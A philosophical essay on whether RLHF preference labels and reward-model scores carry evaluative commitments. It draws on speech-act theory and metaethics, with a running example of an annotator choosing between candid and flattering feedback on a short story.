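# Do preference labels and reward models make evaluative commitments?

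## What a commitment is, and how preference labels become reward scores

A preference label records which of two answers from a language model a person marked as better. Companies that build language models collect these labels in large numbers and use them to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. They then adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

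People usually describe preference labels and reward scores in evaluative terms. An annotator, meaning a person paid or recruited to compare answers, "prefers" one of them, and a high score means that an answer is "good". In ordinary life, someone who tells a friend that one essay is better than another can expect the friend to ask why, and to complain if the advice proves bad. Philosophers say that this speaker has made a commitment. An evaluative commitment binds a person to a claim that something is good, bad, better or worse. It is unclear whether a click on a screen does this, and a number computed from many thousands of clicks is a harder case. The click could be a judgment, a reaction, a prediction of what an employer wants, or simply an input to a training procedure. If it is a judgment, somebody can in principle defend or withdraw what the model learns from it.

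We will use one example throughout. A user pastes a weak short story into a chatbot and asks whether it is ready to submit to a magazine. The chatbot produces two answers. Answer A says kindly that the story is not ready, because the ending depends on a coincidence and the two main characters talk alike. Answer B calls the story vivid and moving and wishes the writer luck. An annotator reads the story and both answers, and clicks A.

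A question like this one has no answer key. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, illustrates this with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude and one from ChatGPT. Which poem is better is a different kind of question from who the president of the United States is, and developers turn to human choices where they cannot write down what a right answer would be. The short story falls between these two cases. A careful reader can check whether the ending rests on a coincidence, but whether that makes the story unready is a separate question, and the annotator seems to take a side on it by clicking.

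### From a click to a trained model

The standard recipe dates from InstructGPT, a model OpenAI described in 2022. Lambert (2026) explains it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The developer first trains a model on sample dialogues, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing text. The developer then collects preference labels, pools them, fits a reward model to them, and trains the language model on the reward model's scores.

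The annotator sees a prompt and, usually, two answers. Many interfaces offer a graded scale, such as five points running from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Some early work used eight points, which rules out ties. Developers commonly reduce these grades to a binary signal before training, so an annotator who found A far better and one who found it barely better both leave a record of A as chosen and B as rejected. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer need only be better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong. Choosing A therefore doesn't establish that A is good advice, since a third answer might have mentioned a worse flaw in the story that A missed.

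Next the developer pools the click with thousands of others, made by different people about different prompts. InstructGPT's reward model used 33,000 prompts. Researchers now often merge datasets from separate sources. *EnGRICH* (2026), a study of reward models that learn from written criticism, combines 60,000 comparisons covering general assistance, code, mathematics, safety, instruction following and writing. Only 12,000 include a human critique, and the rest record just the outcome.

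Any reasons the annotator had for clicking A may well be lost at this point, and this can happen even when she wrote them down. HelpSteer3, a public dataset of 40,500 labelled comparisons, includes written feedback from people. In *RRC* (2026), reward models that generate text learn from both that feedback and the choices, while conventional models, which output only a score, learn only from which answer won.

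To build a conventional reward model, the developer takes a language model and adds a small output layer that produces one number per answer. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* describes how the model is trained to score both answers in a pair. Each update raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's, using a formula that turns the gap between the two scores into a probability of being chosen. Afterwards the reward model can score answers that no annotator has seen. It is hard to tell what the model has learned from any one pair. Answer A differs from answer B in its candour, but also in giving reasons, in mentioning specific passages and perhaps in length. The annotator's click doesn't show which of these differences mattered, and only the other pairs in the pool can help separate their effects.

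In the last step, the language model answers fresh prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT) and the reward model scores the answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm then changes the language model's parameters to make it more likely to produce the kinds of text that scored well. A penalty keeps the model near its starting point, because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want and optimising hard against a proxy gives bad results. If the click on A has any effect when another writer later submits a story, it slightly changes the odds that she gets a candid reply, and that change is mixed with the effects of every other label in the pool.

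### People, models and rules as sources of reward

Human preference labels are now one of several sources of reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes trained reward models, rule-based checks, and judge models, which are language models that compare or grade answers in words.

Rule-based checks dominate where an answer is verifiably right or wrong. A program compares the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution and gives a reward if they match. DeepSeek's R1, the clearest documented recipe for a reasoning model according to Lambert, uses this kind of training at large scale on reasoning problems, then adds reward models for general preferences in a mixed final stage. A program could also check some features of writing, such as whether the short story stays under a magazine's word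 limit, but it could not confirm that the story is ready. For such open-ended tasks, *RRC* assumes that a reward model has to supply the reward.

AI labels compete with human labels more directly, since a judge model can make the same comparison as a human annotator. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model picks which of two answers better fits a written principle, and its choices replace human labels. Much of the appeal of AI labels is their price. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs about a dollar, sometimes more than ten, while an AI label costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but systematically biased. Academic studies find that AI labels perform about as well in training, yet the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive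 advantage. Lambert says the exact balance of human and AI labels in the newest models is unknown.

In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that it engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection", alongside safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning", which could mean preferences from people or from models. So people still provide preference labels for at least one leading company, though nobody outside it can tell how much of the final reward depends on those labels.

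Developers also combine these sources in a single training run. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) uses about 13,000 prompts, 5,000 of them open-ended writing tasks. Each answer is rewarded based on a rubric (a list of criteria for that prompt), an overall score, and constraints that code can check. The full combination gave the strongest and steadiest training curve. In other designs, human labels affect the reward only indirectly. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) starts from pairs of research reports in which people preferred one to the other. It trains a model to write rubrics, partly by rewarding rubrics that rank the human-preferred report first. Those rubrics then supply the rewards for a second model that writes reports. The resulting score looks fully automatic even though it depends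 on people's comparisons, so anyone who wants to know whose judgment it expresses, if anyone's, has to trace it back to those comparisons.

### Guessing, asserting and committing

If the annotator had said "A is better" instead of clicking, what she committed herself to would depend on what she was doing in saying it. Philosophers of language call this the force of an utterance. A speaker may assert, guess, rule or order, sometimes with the same content. Neri Marsili, in *The definition of assertion* (2024), illustrates the difference with a piece of gossip. One speaker says "Luca kissed Mara when they went back home last night", and another says the same thing with "I guess that" in front. Both speakers present the same event, but they are open to different replies.

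It is fair to ask someone who is guessing "What makes you think that?", but odd to ask "Is that true?", because she can answer that she has no idea and merely finds it likely. Someone who asserted the same thing can't give that answer. "I guess A is better" and "A is better" differ in the same way, but an annotator who clicks on A can't add "I guess". Unless the interface offers a tie or a field for confidence, an annotator who is certain about the short story and one who is choosing almost at random produce identical data.

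The idea that to assert something is to commit oneself to its truth goes back to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who compared an assertion to a signed contract. Critics have objected that "commitment" is as obscure as the assertion it is meant to explain. Marsili answers them with a definition on which a speaker commits to a proposition if and only if she performs an act that makes her both accountable and discursively responsible for it.

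One of his sample sentences, "Prospero has brought some Prosecco", illustrates both parts. Imagine a guest says it at a party so that the host does not go out to buy any. If there turns out to be no Prosecco, the host is entitled to reproach the guest and will trust her word a little less next time. Accountability is this liability to criticism or some other social sanction if the claim is false. Others may criticise her, but they do not have to. If the host asks straight away, "How do you know?", the guest owes a reply. She can give a reason (she saw the bottle), refer the host to someone whose word she relied on, or take the claim back. This duty to reply is discursive responsibility, and it applies whether or not the claim is true.

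Marsili argues that accountability and discursive responsibility can each occur without the other. The risk of blame gives a speaker a motive to defend herself, but not an obligation. At a dinner among colleagues, someone says of two absent co-workers, "I bet that they are in bed together right at this moment". Because this is only a guess, he may decline to explain how he knows. But he never invited one of them, and he himself asked the other to stay late at the office. When his colleagues find out, they may properly blame him for what he suggested, so he was accountable without being discursively responsible. The reverse happens in debating, where a person who agrees to argue, in the manner of Jonathan Swift, that eating children is commendable must answer challenges with arguments, but nobody may blame her because the thesis is false. Work on preference labels could easily involve accountability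 without discursive responsibility, since a firm might penalise annotators for wrong clicks and never ask for a reason.

The definition requires an act, which need not be a statement. Someone who announces "I hereby commit myself to the proposition that Socrates never existed" takes on both liabilities. Marsili and the philosopher Peter Pagin hold that this person still has not asserted that Socrates never existed. Assertion also requires the speaker to utter words with that content and present it as true. A click involves no words, so it would be a poor candidate for an assertion in this strict sense. It could still be a commitment, which makes commitment the more useful notion for studying labels.

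The absence of a challenge shows little by itself about whether a speaker has made a claim. People don't ask "Is that true?" when someone says "I am uttering a sentence", because the answer is already settled, or when someone says "Eat the damn cake!", because an order makes no claim to defend. Marsili calls the challenge redundant in the first case and illegitimate in the second, and only an illegitimate challenge shows that the speaker has nothing to answer for. The people who use a finished model seldom ask its annotators "How do you know that A is better?", but that doesn't show whether the annotators made a claim.

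### Attitude and status

The word "commitment" can also mean an attitude, that is, a belief, preference or other state of mind in which a person actually holds an evaluation. For example, people say that someone is committed to honesty in criticism when they mean that she believes in it. Marsili instead defines commitment as a status that a person has when her act leaves her open to criticism and to demands for reasons, whatever she privately thinks.

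A liar can have the status without the attitude. In another of Marsili's examples, Giotto swears that he did not eat the Nutella. Suppose he did. He does not believe what he says, but others can still ask him whether it is true and blame him when they find the empty jar. Explaining that he never believed it would not help him. The attitude can also occur without the status. A friend who reads the short story, thinks it weak and keeps quiet has evaluated it, but she has put nothing forward that she must defend.

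Two annotators can choose the same response for different reasons. One clicks A, the franker response, because she thinks candour serves the writer best. The other thinks encouragement would do more good, but clicks A because her instructions favour frank feedback. Studying their beliefs would reveal this difference, but it would not settle what either annotator is accountable for, which depends on what the click counts as doing and for whom.

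Pressure and anonymity complicate a speaker's commitment without removing it. In the textbook version of his story, Galileo declared under duress that the Sun goes round the Earth, and nobody holds it against him. Marsili replies that an excuse presupposes something to be excused from. Anonymous internet comments are harder for his account. Readers cannot sanction the speakers, and Pagin concludes that such speakers take on hardly any commitment. Marsili answers that readers would be entitled to criticise them if they ever learned who they were. Being unable to do so in practice explains why people trust anonymous claims less, but it does not remove the commitment. This seems right for someone who posts a claim on a message board, but it applies only partly to annotators. The user who gets the candid reply cannot trace the annotator who once clicked A, and on this view that alone does not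 release the annotator from commitment. But it is still in question whether the annotator told anybody anything, as the anonymous poster plainly did.

The distinction also matters for the reward model. Whether the model holds an evaluation is a question about its internal states, while whether its score binds anyone is a question about a social practice. The score might bind the company that deploys the model even if, as many philosophers hold, a machine cannot assert anything.

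Three questions apply at every step from the click to the trained model. The first is what claim, if any, the label or score expresses. The click on A might mean that A is better advice for this writer, that the annotator likes A more, that A fits the instructions better, or that A is the less bad of two poor answers. The second is who, if anyone, is bound by that claim. It could be the annotator, the firm that hired her, or the developer who wrote the instructions. The third is what would count as evidence of the commitment. Evidence about status would include a practice of asking the source for reasons, blaming it for errors, or letting it withdraw a verdict. Evidence about attitude would have to come from the source's own behaviour, such as whether the same annotator clicks A again when shown the same story and the same two answers a month later.

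## What calling something better commits a speaker to

Suppose the annotator tells a colleague, "Answer A is better." These words can plainly express an evaluation, so they are a useful comparison for the click. Philosophers disagree about what state of mind a sincere speaker expresses with them, and about what she then has to defend. Most of their theories came from debates over moral words such as "wrong", but several of these philosophers also applied their theories to ordinary praise, including praise of books and pictures.

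Under any of these theories, "A is better" is incomplete until it is clear what A is better as. Peter Geach makes a similar point about "good" in *Good and Evil* (1956), where he objects to treating it like an ordinary adjective such as "red". A red car is a red thing, but a good car is good as a car, and the qualities that make it good have little in common with those that make advice good. Answer A may be better advice while answer B is better consolation. The annotator presumably means that A is the better reply to a writer who asked whether her story was ready to submit.

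### Evaluations as beliefs

According to cognitivism, the simplest theory, someone who sincerely says that A is better believes that it is, and her belief is true or false. Opponents of cognitivism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*, deny that moral statements have substantial truth conditions and deny that people who make them are typically expressing beliefs. A cognitivist can apply Marsili's account of commitment to "A is better" without changing it. The annotator is obliged to give reasons if her colleague asks why, and she may have to take the verdict back if the ending turns out not to depend on a coincidence. Her feelings about A do not matter, since she may find its tone chilly and still believe that it is the better answer.

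Cognitivists then have to explain what the belief is about. *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) discusses one family of answers. Roughly, for A to be better is for people to be disposed to favour it under suitable conditions, such as when they are well informed and thinking calmly. Preference labels would then be evidence about what is better, and careful annotators would supply stronger evidence than hurried ones.

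The philosopher Charles Stevenson had already objected to definitions of this kind in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937). If "good" meant what most people would approve of once they knew all about it, a vote among informed people would settle whether something was good. Yet someone with a low opinion of popular taste could accept the result and still deny that the thing was good. Stevenson called such a definition "democratic propaganda in the guise of a definition". His objection also applies to the view that a majority of preference labels settles whether A is better.

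### Evaluations as attitudes

Expressivists hold that an evaluation expresses an attitude, such as approval or a plan, instead of an ordinary belief. A. J. Ayer defended emotivism, a blunt early version of this view, in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). On his view, a person who says "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that the other person stole the money. "Wrongly" functions like a horrified tone of voice, showing the speaker's disapproval without reporting it. Ayer says the same of aesthetic words such as "beautiful". By extension, an annotator who says "A is better" shows that she favours A, and a colleague who replies "No, B is" does not, strictly speaking, contradict her.

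Ayer still leaves some room for argument. He thinks people who seem to be disputing values are really disputing facts, or whether a case falls under a principle they already share. If the annotator disapproves of all flattery, her colleague can point out that B is flattery, and she must then disapprove of B to be consistent. If the colleague has nothing against flattery, neither can offer the other an argument about whether it is bad. So even on this account, others can challenge the annotator's facts and consistency, though they cannot ask her to justify the principle.

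Stevenson gives more weight to influence. He wants an account of "good" in which people can genuinely disagree about what is good, recognising something as good makes a person more inclined to favour it, and science alone cannot settle what is good. He suggests that "This is good" means something like "I do like this; do so as well", although the influence is subtler than a command. He imagines two people planning an evening. One says it would be better to go to the cinema, and the other prefers the symphony. Neither is mistaken about what the other wants. They disagree because each is trying to change the other's wishes, and they do this by giving reasons, such as that Garbo is on at the cinema or that Toscanini is conducting. Reasons like these can end a disagreement only if it rests on different beliefs. A sympathetic person and a cold one might know every consequence of a public dole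 and still disagree about whether it would be good.

This fits the annotator's remark to her colleague, since she may well want him to favour A too. It fits a silent click less well, because she has no listener whose wishes she could change.

Allan Gibbard, a later American expressivist, explains evaluations by plans rather than by feelings, as Ayer did. Gibbard (2009), in *Concepts of Concepts as Normative*, describes normative beliefs as "states of planning, or more generally, restrictions on states of planning". To judge that A is the answer to give is then, roughly, to plan to give it if one were in the chatbot's position. Alisabeth Ayars, in *Deciding for Others*, also links normative judgment to decision but explains judgments about other people differently. On her view, to judge that Mary should do something is to decide that Mary do it, whereas for Gibbard it is to plan what to do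 if one turned out to be Mary. Clicking A looks more like the kind of decision Ayars describes, since the annotator is helping to choose what another party will say. On either view, an evaluation extends beyond the present moment, which a passing feeling need not do. Someone who finds that she cannot carry out two of her plans together has a reason to revise one of them.

### Evaluations as standards for like cases

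The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare agreed with the emotivists that evaluations do more than describe. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, he thought they had confused what people do in saying something with what they bring about by saying it. In calling A better, the annotator commends it, whether or not her words have the effect of winning the colleague over. In *Commending and Choosing*, a chapter of his 1952 book, Hare explains that to commend a thing is to make known a standard for judging things of its class. His theory is called prescriptivism because it holds that assenting to an evaluation involves assenting to a prescription about what to choose or do.

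R. M. Hare's best-known illustration, which *Non-factualism and Evaluative Supervenience* quotes, concerns two pictures in a gallery, one an exact replica of the other. Nobody can sensibly say that they are alike in every respect except that one is a good picture and the other is not. If the verdicts differ, the pictures must differ in some other way too. So if the annotator calls A better for this story, she must also call it better for a second story with the same faults, from a writer in the same position, or point to a difference that matters.

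Hare (1952), in *The Language of Morals*, also gives a way of telling when a choice carries a standard. He imagines a man who can foresee every effect of his actions but has no principles. Asked why he chose as he did, the man might say that he just felt like it and might choose differently another time. Or he might name the effects that decided him, and then he has begun to form a principle. "We are always setting precedents for ourselves," Hare writes. He does not expect people to be able to state their principles, just as trappers know where to put a trap but often cannot explain why. Principles can also change. A learner driver who has been taught to signal before stopping keeps both hands on the wheel instead of signalling when a child runs into the road, and from then on accepts the rule with an exception for emergencies. Similarly, an annotator who would choose B for a nervous ten-year-old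 is not being inconsistent if she would make the same exception for other children.

Many people seem to fail Hare's test without being insincere. The annotator might say A is better, then give the reply in B when a friend shows her a weak story. Hare's first response was that such people either cannot help themselves or are using the evaluative word in a weakened sense. He also recognised that people use value words to report a standard they do not share. Gibbard's view faces a similar difficulty, since people apparently can judge an action right without planning to do it. A reasonable compromise is to treat occasional lapses as weakness, and to doubt the evaluation when the speaker's choices never follow it.

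Hybrid theorists say that an evaluation expresses both a belief and an attitude. Stevenson himself later proposed something close to this. Leslie Allan's *A Defence of Emotivism* sets out a version in which "This is good" means that the thing has certain qualities, while the word "good" also expresses the speaker's approval and invites the hearer's. "A is better" might then mean that A is franker and more specific than B, while expressing approval of A. The annotator could go wrong because A lacks those qualities or because she does not actually favour answers that have them. The proposal's weak point is the list of qualities. If her colleague has warmth in mind when he says "better", their beliefs are about different things, and only their attitudes conflict.

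### An evaluation inside a conditional

Evaluations also turn up in sentences where nobody is evaluating anything. Consider an inference that a developer might make:

1. Answer A is better than answer B.
2. If answer A is better than answer B, the developer should train the chatbot towards answers like A.
3. So the developer should train the chatbot towards answers like A.

The argument looks valid. But a colleague who prefers B can accept the second line while rejecting the first. If "A is better" means something like "Hurrah for A!", the first line is a cheer and the second contains none. The phrase would then mean different things in the two lines, so the conclusion would not follow. Mark Schroeder (2012), in *Frege–Geach problem*, compares Ayer's "wrong" with "dammit", a word that clearly has no place in an if-clause.

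This difficulty is the Frege-Geach problem, named after Gottlob Frege, who distinguished the content of a sentence from the act of asserting it, and Geach, who used the distinction against non-cognitivists. Jack Woods writes in *The Frege-Geach Problem* that it arises for any view that explains content by force or by something similar, such as expression. It would therefore also arise for the view that a preference label means only "Choose this one!"

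Gibbard's reply relies on what he calls "restrictions on states of planning". Someone who accepts the conditional rules out the combination of ranking A above B and planning, for the developer's situation, not to train towards answers like A. The colleague who prefers B can also rule out that combination, because doing so leaves open how to rank A. Someone who ranks A first, accepts the conditional and still rejects the conclusion is in the combination of states she has ruled out, a mistake that resembles holding contradictory beliefs. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2012) reports that most contemporary non-cognitivists follow a broader programme of this sort, which Simon Blackburn named quasi-realism. They try to explain every feature of moral talk that seems to require moral beliefs without appealing to such beliefs.

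The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* lists a puzzle about negation among the difficulties that remain for expressivism. A person may fail to think that A is better than B, think that A is not better, or think that B is better. If thinking A better is just favouring A over B, the first case is the absence of that attitude and the third is the opposite attitude, but no attitude obviously fits the second. An expressivist can add another state, such as being settled on treating either answer as acceptable, but then has to explain why it conflicts with favouring A. A binary label has a similar gap, since an annotator can say that A is not better only by choosing B.

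Cognitivists avoid this problem because what someone believes can also appear in a conditional. Whichever theory is right, though, a speaker must be able to reason from an evaluation. Someone who judges A better than B and accepts a conditional that begins "if A is better than B" has to accept its conclusion or give up one of the premises, whereas merely wincing at B doesn't make it inconsistent not to wince at a similar answer tomorrow. This gives a test for any source of evaluations, though whether a reward model could pass it is a separate question.

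### Liking, preferring and judging better

The data are usually called "preference" data, and the word has several meanings. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that mathematically a preference is just an ordering of two options. One can read it as a disposition to choose one option, as liking one more, or as an all-things-considered judgment in its favour. These can differ within a single annotator, who may enjoy answer B's warmth, judge answer A better, and be disposed to choose whichever is shorter when she is tired.

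The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012) that preferences in economics are best understood as total comparative evaluations. They are comparative because they rank one thing against another, and total because they take in everything that matters to the person. On this account, a preference is more than a liking because it takes some thought and can rest on a mistake. It also differs from a choice, which depends on beliefs as well, so an annotator who misreads the labels on the screen may choose B while preferring A. Preferring an answer is still not quite the same as judging it better, because her preference may reflect her pay or her wish to finish early, and neither affects which answer is better for the writer.

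Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that a record of preferences without the reasons is a poor guide to what the same people would endorse in a new case. They propose modelling decisions in three stages. A person first evaluates the options under separate concepts, such as honesty or kindness. She then commensurates, or weighs these evaluations against one another where she can, and finally she decides. They accept that people often skip the stages out of habit, but say that a habitual choice can still make sense in the light of the person's values. Hare's trapper is a similar case.

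An annotator may find A better in candour and B better in kindness, and have no view about which matters more here. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap and distinguish it from finding the options equally good. The standard model of noisy choice cannot represent the difference. It makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to exp(*βU*), where *U* is the option's expected utility and *β* measures how reliably the person picks the option with higher utility. At *β* = 0, choices are random. If annotators with a gap split evenly between A and B, a model with any positive *β* gives the two answers equal utility, as it would if the annotators had found them equally good. A small improvement to one answer can separate the two cases. An annotator who found A and B equally good should prefer B once a clumsy phrase in it is corrected, so one who is still torn did not find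 them equally good.

### "Helpful" and "harmless" as thick terms

Philosophers call "better" a thin term because it ranks things without describing them. A thick term such as "brave" describes and evaluates at once. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think most of the concepts people reason with are thick, and they criticise alignment methods for treating judgments made under a particular norm as if they were all-things-considered preferences. Developers often ask annotators which answer is more "helpful" or more "harmless", so it matters what each word commits an annotator to.

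Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that one judges whether an action is helpful by estimating the goals of the person being helped and then asking whether the action served those goals. That judgment is mostly descriptive. Calling an action helpful also doesn't require approving of it, since a lookout is helpful to a burglar. The evaluation lies mainly in deciding which goals count. A is more helpful if the writer wants to see her story in a magazine, but B might be if what she really wants is the courage to go on writing. She asked whether the story was ready, which favours the first reading, but an annotator who settles on that reading has judged which of her goals deserves priority.

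"Harmless" is evaluative because "harm" is. A's criticism may hurt the writer, and B's praise may lead her to repeated rejections. To say which answer is more harmless, an annotator must decide whether hurt feelings are a harm or a normal effect of good advice. Calling an answer harmless is also faint praise, because a refusal to read the story would be harmless but useless.

Emotivists can try to separate the descriptive meaning of words like "helpful" and "harmless" from their emotive meaning. *Emotive Theory of Ethics* says this is easy for words like "brave". That seems right for "helpful" once somebody has fixed the goal, but less so for "harmless", because calling something harmless already depends on a view about what is bad for people. In either case, an annotator who calls A more helpful is not yet committed to calling A better, since she would still have to weigh helpfulness against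 everything else.

### What a judgment of taste leaves to defend

Suppose a second reader says of the writer's work, "This story is dull." Some philosophers would say that the remark is true only relative to a taste. *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement* (James Dreier, 2009) calls one version of this view Indexical Relativism. On this version, the sentence gets part of its content from the context of use, so it means roughly "dull by my taste". The reader then has very little to defend, because she is right if the story bored her and would bore her again. But someone who answers "No, it's gripping" would be talking about his own taste, so the two would not disagree. Stevenson had objected to defining "good" as "desired by me" for the same reason.

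Other relativists, including John MacFarlane, say the truth of the remark depends on the taste of whoever assesses it. A reader whose taste changes then has to take back what she said earlier, so the remark gives her a modest commitment. Expressivists say that the two readers disagree in attitude. Dreier argues that the rivals to Indexical Relativism, including expressivism, do not solve the problem of disagreement as promised.

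Even if no theory here is satisfactory, a person who calls a story dull usually commits herself to something. She must have read it, and her boredom must come from the story and not from a headache. An annotator who says "A is better" commits herself to more. Part of her verdict can be checked against the story, and the rest depends partly on the taste of magazine editors, which she can be wrong about, so she cannot defend the verdict just by reporting what she enjoys.

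The following table applies the theories to any source that ranks A above B, whether a person or a machine.

| Theory | What the source needs | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitivism | A belief that A is better, which answers to grounds | It keeps the verdict after learning that its grounds are false |
| Ayer's emotivism | A feeling in favour of A, consistent with its own principles | It has no feelings about either answer |
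| Stevenson's emotivism | A favourable interest in A and words suited to spreading that interest | It is indifferent to A |
| Gibbard's expressivism | A plan, or a restriction on plans, that favours giving A | It regularly plans the opposite for the same situation |
| Hare's prescriptivism | A standard that it applies to all like cases and lets guide its choices | It reverses the verdict on an identical case and can cite no difference |
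| Hybrid views | A belief about A's qualities and approval of answers that have them | It lacks either the belief or the approval |
| Indexical Relativism about taste | A taste of its own that favours A | Its ranking does not reflect any taste that it has |

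## What an annotator does by choosing one answer

The annotator in the example reads the writer's question and the two answers, then presses a button without ever saying "A is better". The same press could serve several purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* describes a person who bows deeply. An onlooker can't tell from the movement alone whether the person is showing respect, has indigestion or is looking for a contact lens. Similarly, what the annotator is committed to depends on the force of her click, meaning the kind of act it is. One clue is which challenges it would be fair to put to her.

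### Findings and decisions

J. L. Austin's *How To Do Things with Words* divides utterances into five families by their force. Two of them fit the annotator's work especially well. One is the verdictive, in which a speaker gives a finding based on evidence or reasons, as a jury or an umpire does. The finding may concern fact or value, and it need not be official or final, so a rough estimate counts. Austin's examples include "grade", "rank" and "rate", which are also ordinary words for what annotators do.

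A speaker uses an exercitive to exercise a power, a right or some influence. Austin's examples include "choose", "vote for", "order" and "recommend". He describes an exercitive as "a decision that something is to be so", whereas a verdictive is a judgment that it already is so. For example, assessing damages is a verdictive and awarding them is an exercitive. The usual vocabulary of preference data mixes the two, since annotators "rank" the answers and the dataset lists one as "chosen".

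John Searle describes a related difference in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may contain the same words. If the man buys pork chops and the detective writes "bacon", the detective can fix the mistake by changing the word. If the man buys pork chops when his own list has "bacon" on it, he can't fix the mistake by changing the list. Searle calls this a difference in direction of fit. The detective's list, like a statement, has a word-to-world direction of fit because its words have to match what happened. The shopper's list has the opposite direction because what he buys has to match the words.

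### Five readings of the click on A

On the weakest reading, the click means only "I like A more". A colleague could ask the annotator whether she really does, but pointing out that A misreads the story's ending would not show that she is wrong about what she likes. She commits herself to little more than being sincere. The click might also be a reaction, like applause, instead of a report of her feelings. Austin classes reactions as "behabitives" and says that they leave special room for insincerity. They can also commit a person to similar conduct. If the annotator applauded A's candour and then flattered a friend about an equally weak story, she could be accused of hypocrisy.

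If the click means "A is better", it is a verdictive about value. Her colleague may ask "Is that true?" or "How do you know?", and she should be able to answer by pointing to something in the story or the answers. If her grounds turn out to be false, she should find others or withdraw the verdict. Asking her "Who are you to decide?" would be strange, because she has not decided anything. Her colleague could still doubt her competence, perhaps because she has never read submissions for a magazine.

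Urmson (1950), in *On Grading*, argued that grading is a distinct activity that can't be reduced to describing a thing or expressing feelings about it. For example, a person who puts an apple in the top grade does more than record its size and blemishes, because the grades are ranked, but she need not want to eat it. Austin was more cautious about what this could explain, and thought that philosophers would not understand the word "good" until they had a complete list of acts such as grading and commending and knew how those acts were related.

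By choosing A, the annotator might instead mean that A fits the rules better. This is also a finding that can be true or false, but she would support it by citing a rule, such as an instruction to name specific faults. If her colleague thinks the rule is bad, he should take that up with whoever wrote it. Her choice can be correct even if she agrees with him and thinks B is the better answer.

Choosing A could also mean "Most people would prefer A". Austin counts estimates as verdictives, so this is a finding too, but it is about other people, and a survey could refute it. If her colleague asks how she knows, she can't just say that the story's ending depends on a coincidence, because most people might not notice or might not care. On this reading, an annotator who believes that most people like praise should click B, even if she is certain that A is better.

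Finally, the click could mean "Make the system answer like A". This is an exercitive, and it has the same direction of fit as the shopper's list. It would be out of place to ask whether it is true, but fair to ask what entitles the annotator to decide, because a person can exercise a power only if she has it. Austin says that exercitives commit people to the consequences of what they do. But the annotator has very little power. Her label is one of thousands, and the developer may never use it. Lambert's *Lecture 8* describes a typical contract for human data, worth about $500,000, in which the buyer throws out much of the first batches. The annotator is therefore more like a voter or an adviser than someone giving an order. A voter has to be entitled to vote, but she does not have to prove that her candidate is the best.

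### Why training does not turn a click into an order

Developers collect labels to train models, but that doesn't make every click an instruction to the developer. If another shopper finds the detective's list and buys everything on it, the detective still hasn't ordered any groceries, because he only made a record that somebody else used as a shopping list.

Developers use labels in both ways. A developer who removes a label because the annotator misread the story is treating it like an entry on the detective's list, which can be wrong about what it records. A developer who adjusts a model until its scores agree with the labels is treating them like the shopper's list. If the finished chatbot still flatters writers, changing the old label from A to B would make the records agree with the chatbot without making the chatbot more candid. What the annotator was doing depends on what the developer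 asked her and what they both understood her answer to be, not on which way the developer uses the label.

A single act can both state a finding and change something. Austin observes that when an umpire gives a batsman out, the batsman is out, but the umpire is still claiming to be correct on the evidence. An annotator's click is similar. It makes A the "chosen" answer in the dataset whatever A's merits, but if the developer asked which answer is better, the annotator can still get it wrong. When the question is worded that way, the click seems best described as a verdict with an official effect.

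Austin thinks that a person who gives a verdict has to support it and act consistently with it, and may also have to carry out what follows from it, as a court that finds for one side may have to award damages. An annotator's verdict commits her only to judging similar cases alike and defending the verdict if asked, because the developer does the training that follows from it.

### Whether a click presents anything as true

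One objection to treating the click as a claim is that Marsili requires an assertion to be put into words, and the letter A on a button is not a sentence that could be true or false.

The best reply is that the click answers a question. If a colleague asks "Which answer is better?" and the annotator says "A", she has claimed that A is better, because the question supplies the missing words. Marsili requires words, but he allows them to be an elliptical fragment of a sentence. Pressing a button marked "A" beneath the same written question seems to have the same content. A traveller who walks through the green channel at an airport also makes a claim without speaking, namely that she has no goods to declare, and customs officers can penalise her if it is false.

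This reply works only when the annotator is asked a question. Lambert's examples of labelling interfaces include one that asks "Which response is better?", one with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and one where users pick one of several generated images. Someone who picks an image may just be taking the one she wants to use. A thumbs-up could be a verdict on the answer, a thank-you, or a sign that the user has finished. Without a question, "I like this" is usually the safer reading. The wording of the question also matters a great deal. "Which do you prefer?", "Which is better?" and "Which should the assistant say?" call for different claims, although the developer may store the answers in the same format.

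Even when a click has definite content, it may not carry a commitment. A student who marks A in a multiple-choice exam has given an answer and will lose marks if it is wrong. But if asked how she knew, she can say that she guessed, and nobody has been misled. Marsili accepts that even a guess arguably presents its content as true. The reply answers the objection about content but leaves open whether an annotator is more like a witness or an exam candidate, which depends on the terms of her work. If the developer tells annotators to skip any pair they can't judge, a click implies that the annotator had grounds for her choice. If they must answer every item, she can fairly say that she was guessing.

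### When "neither" is not an option

The interface for early Claude models used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so an annotator who thought the answers equally good still had to favour one. Lambert notes that the number of points and whether ties are allowed both affect the data a developer gets.

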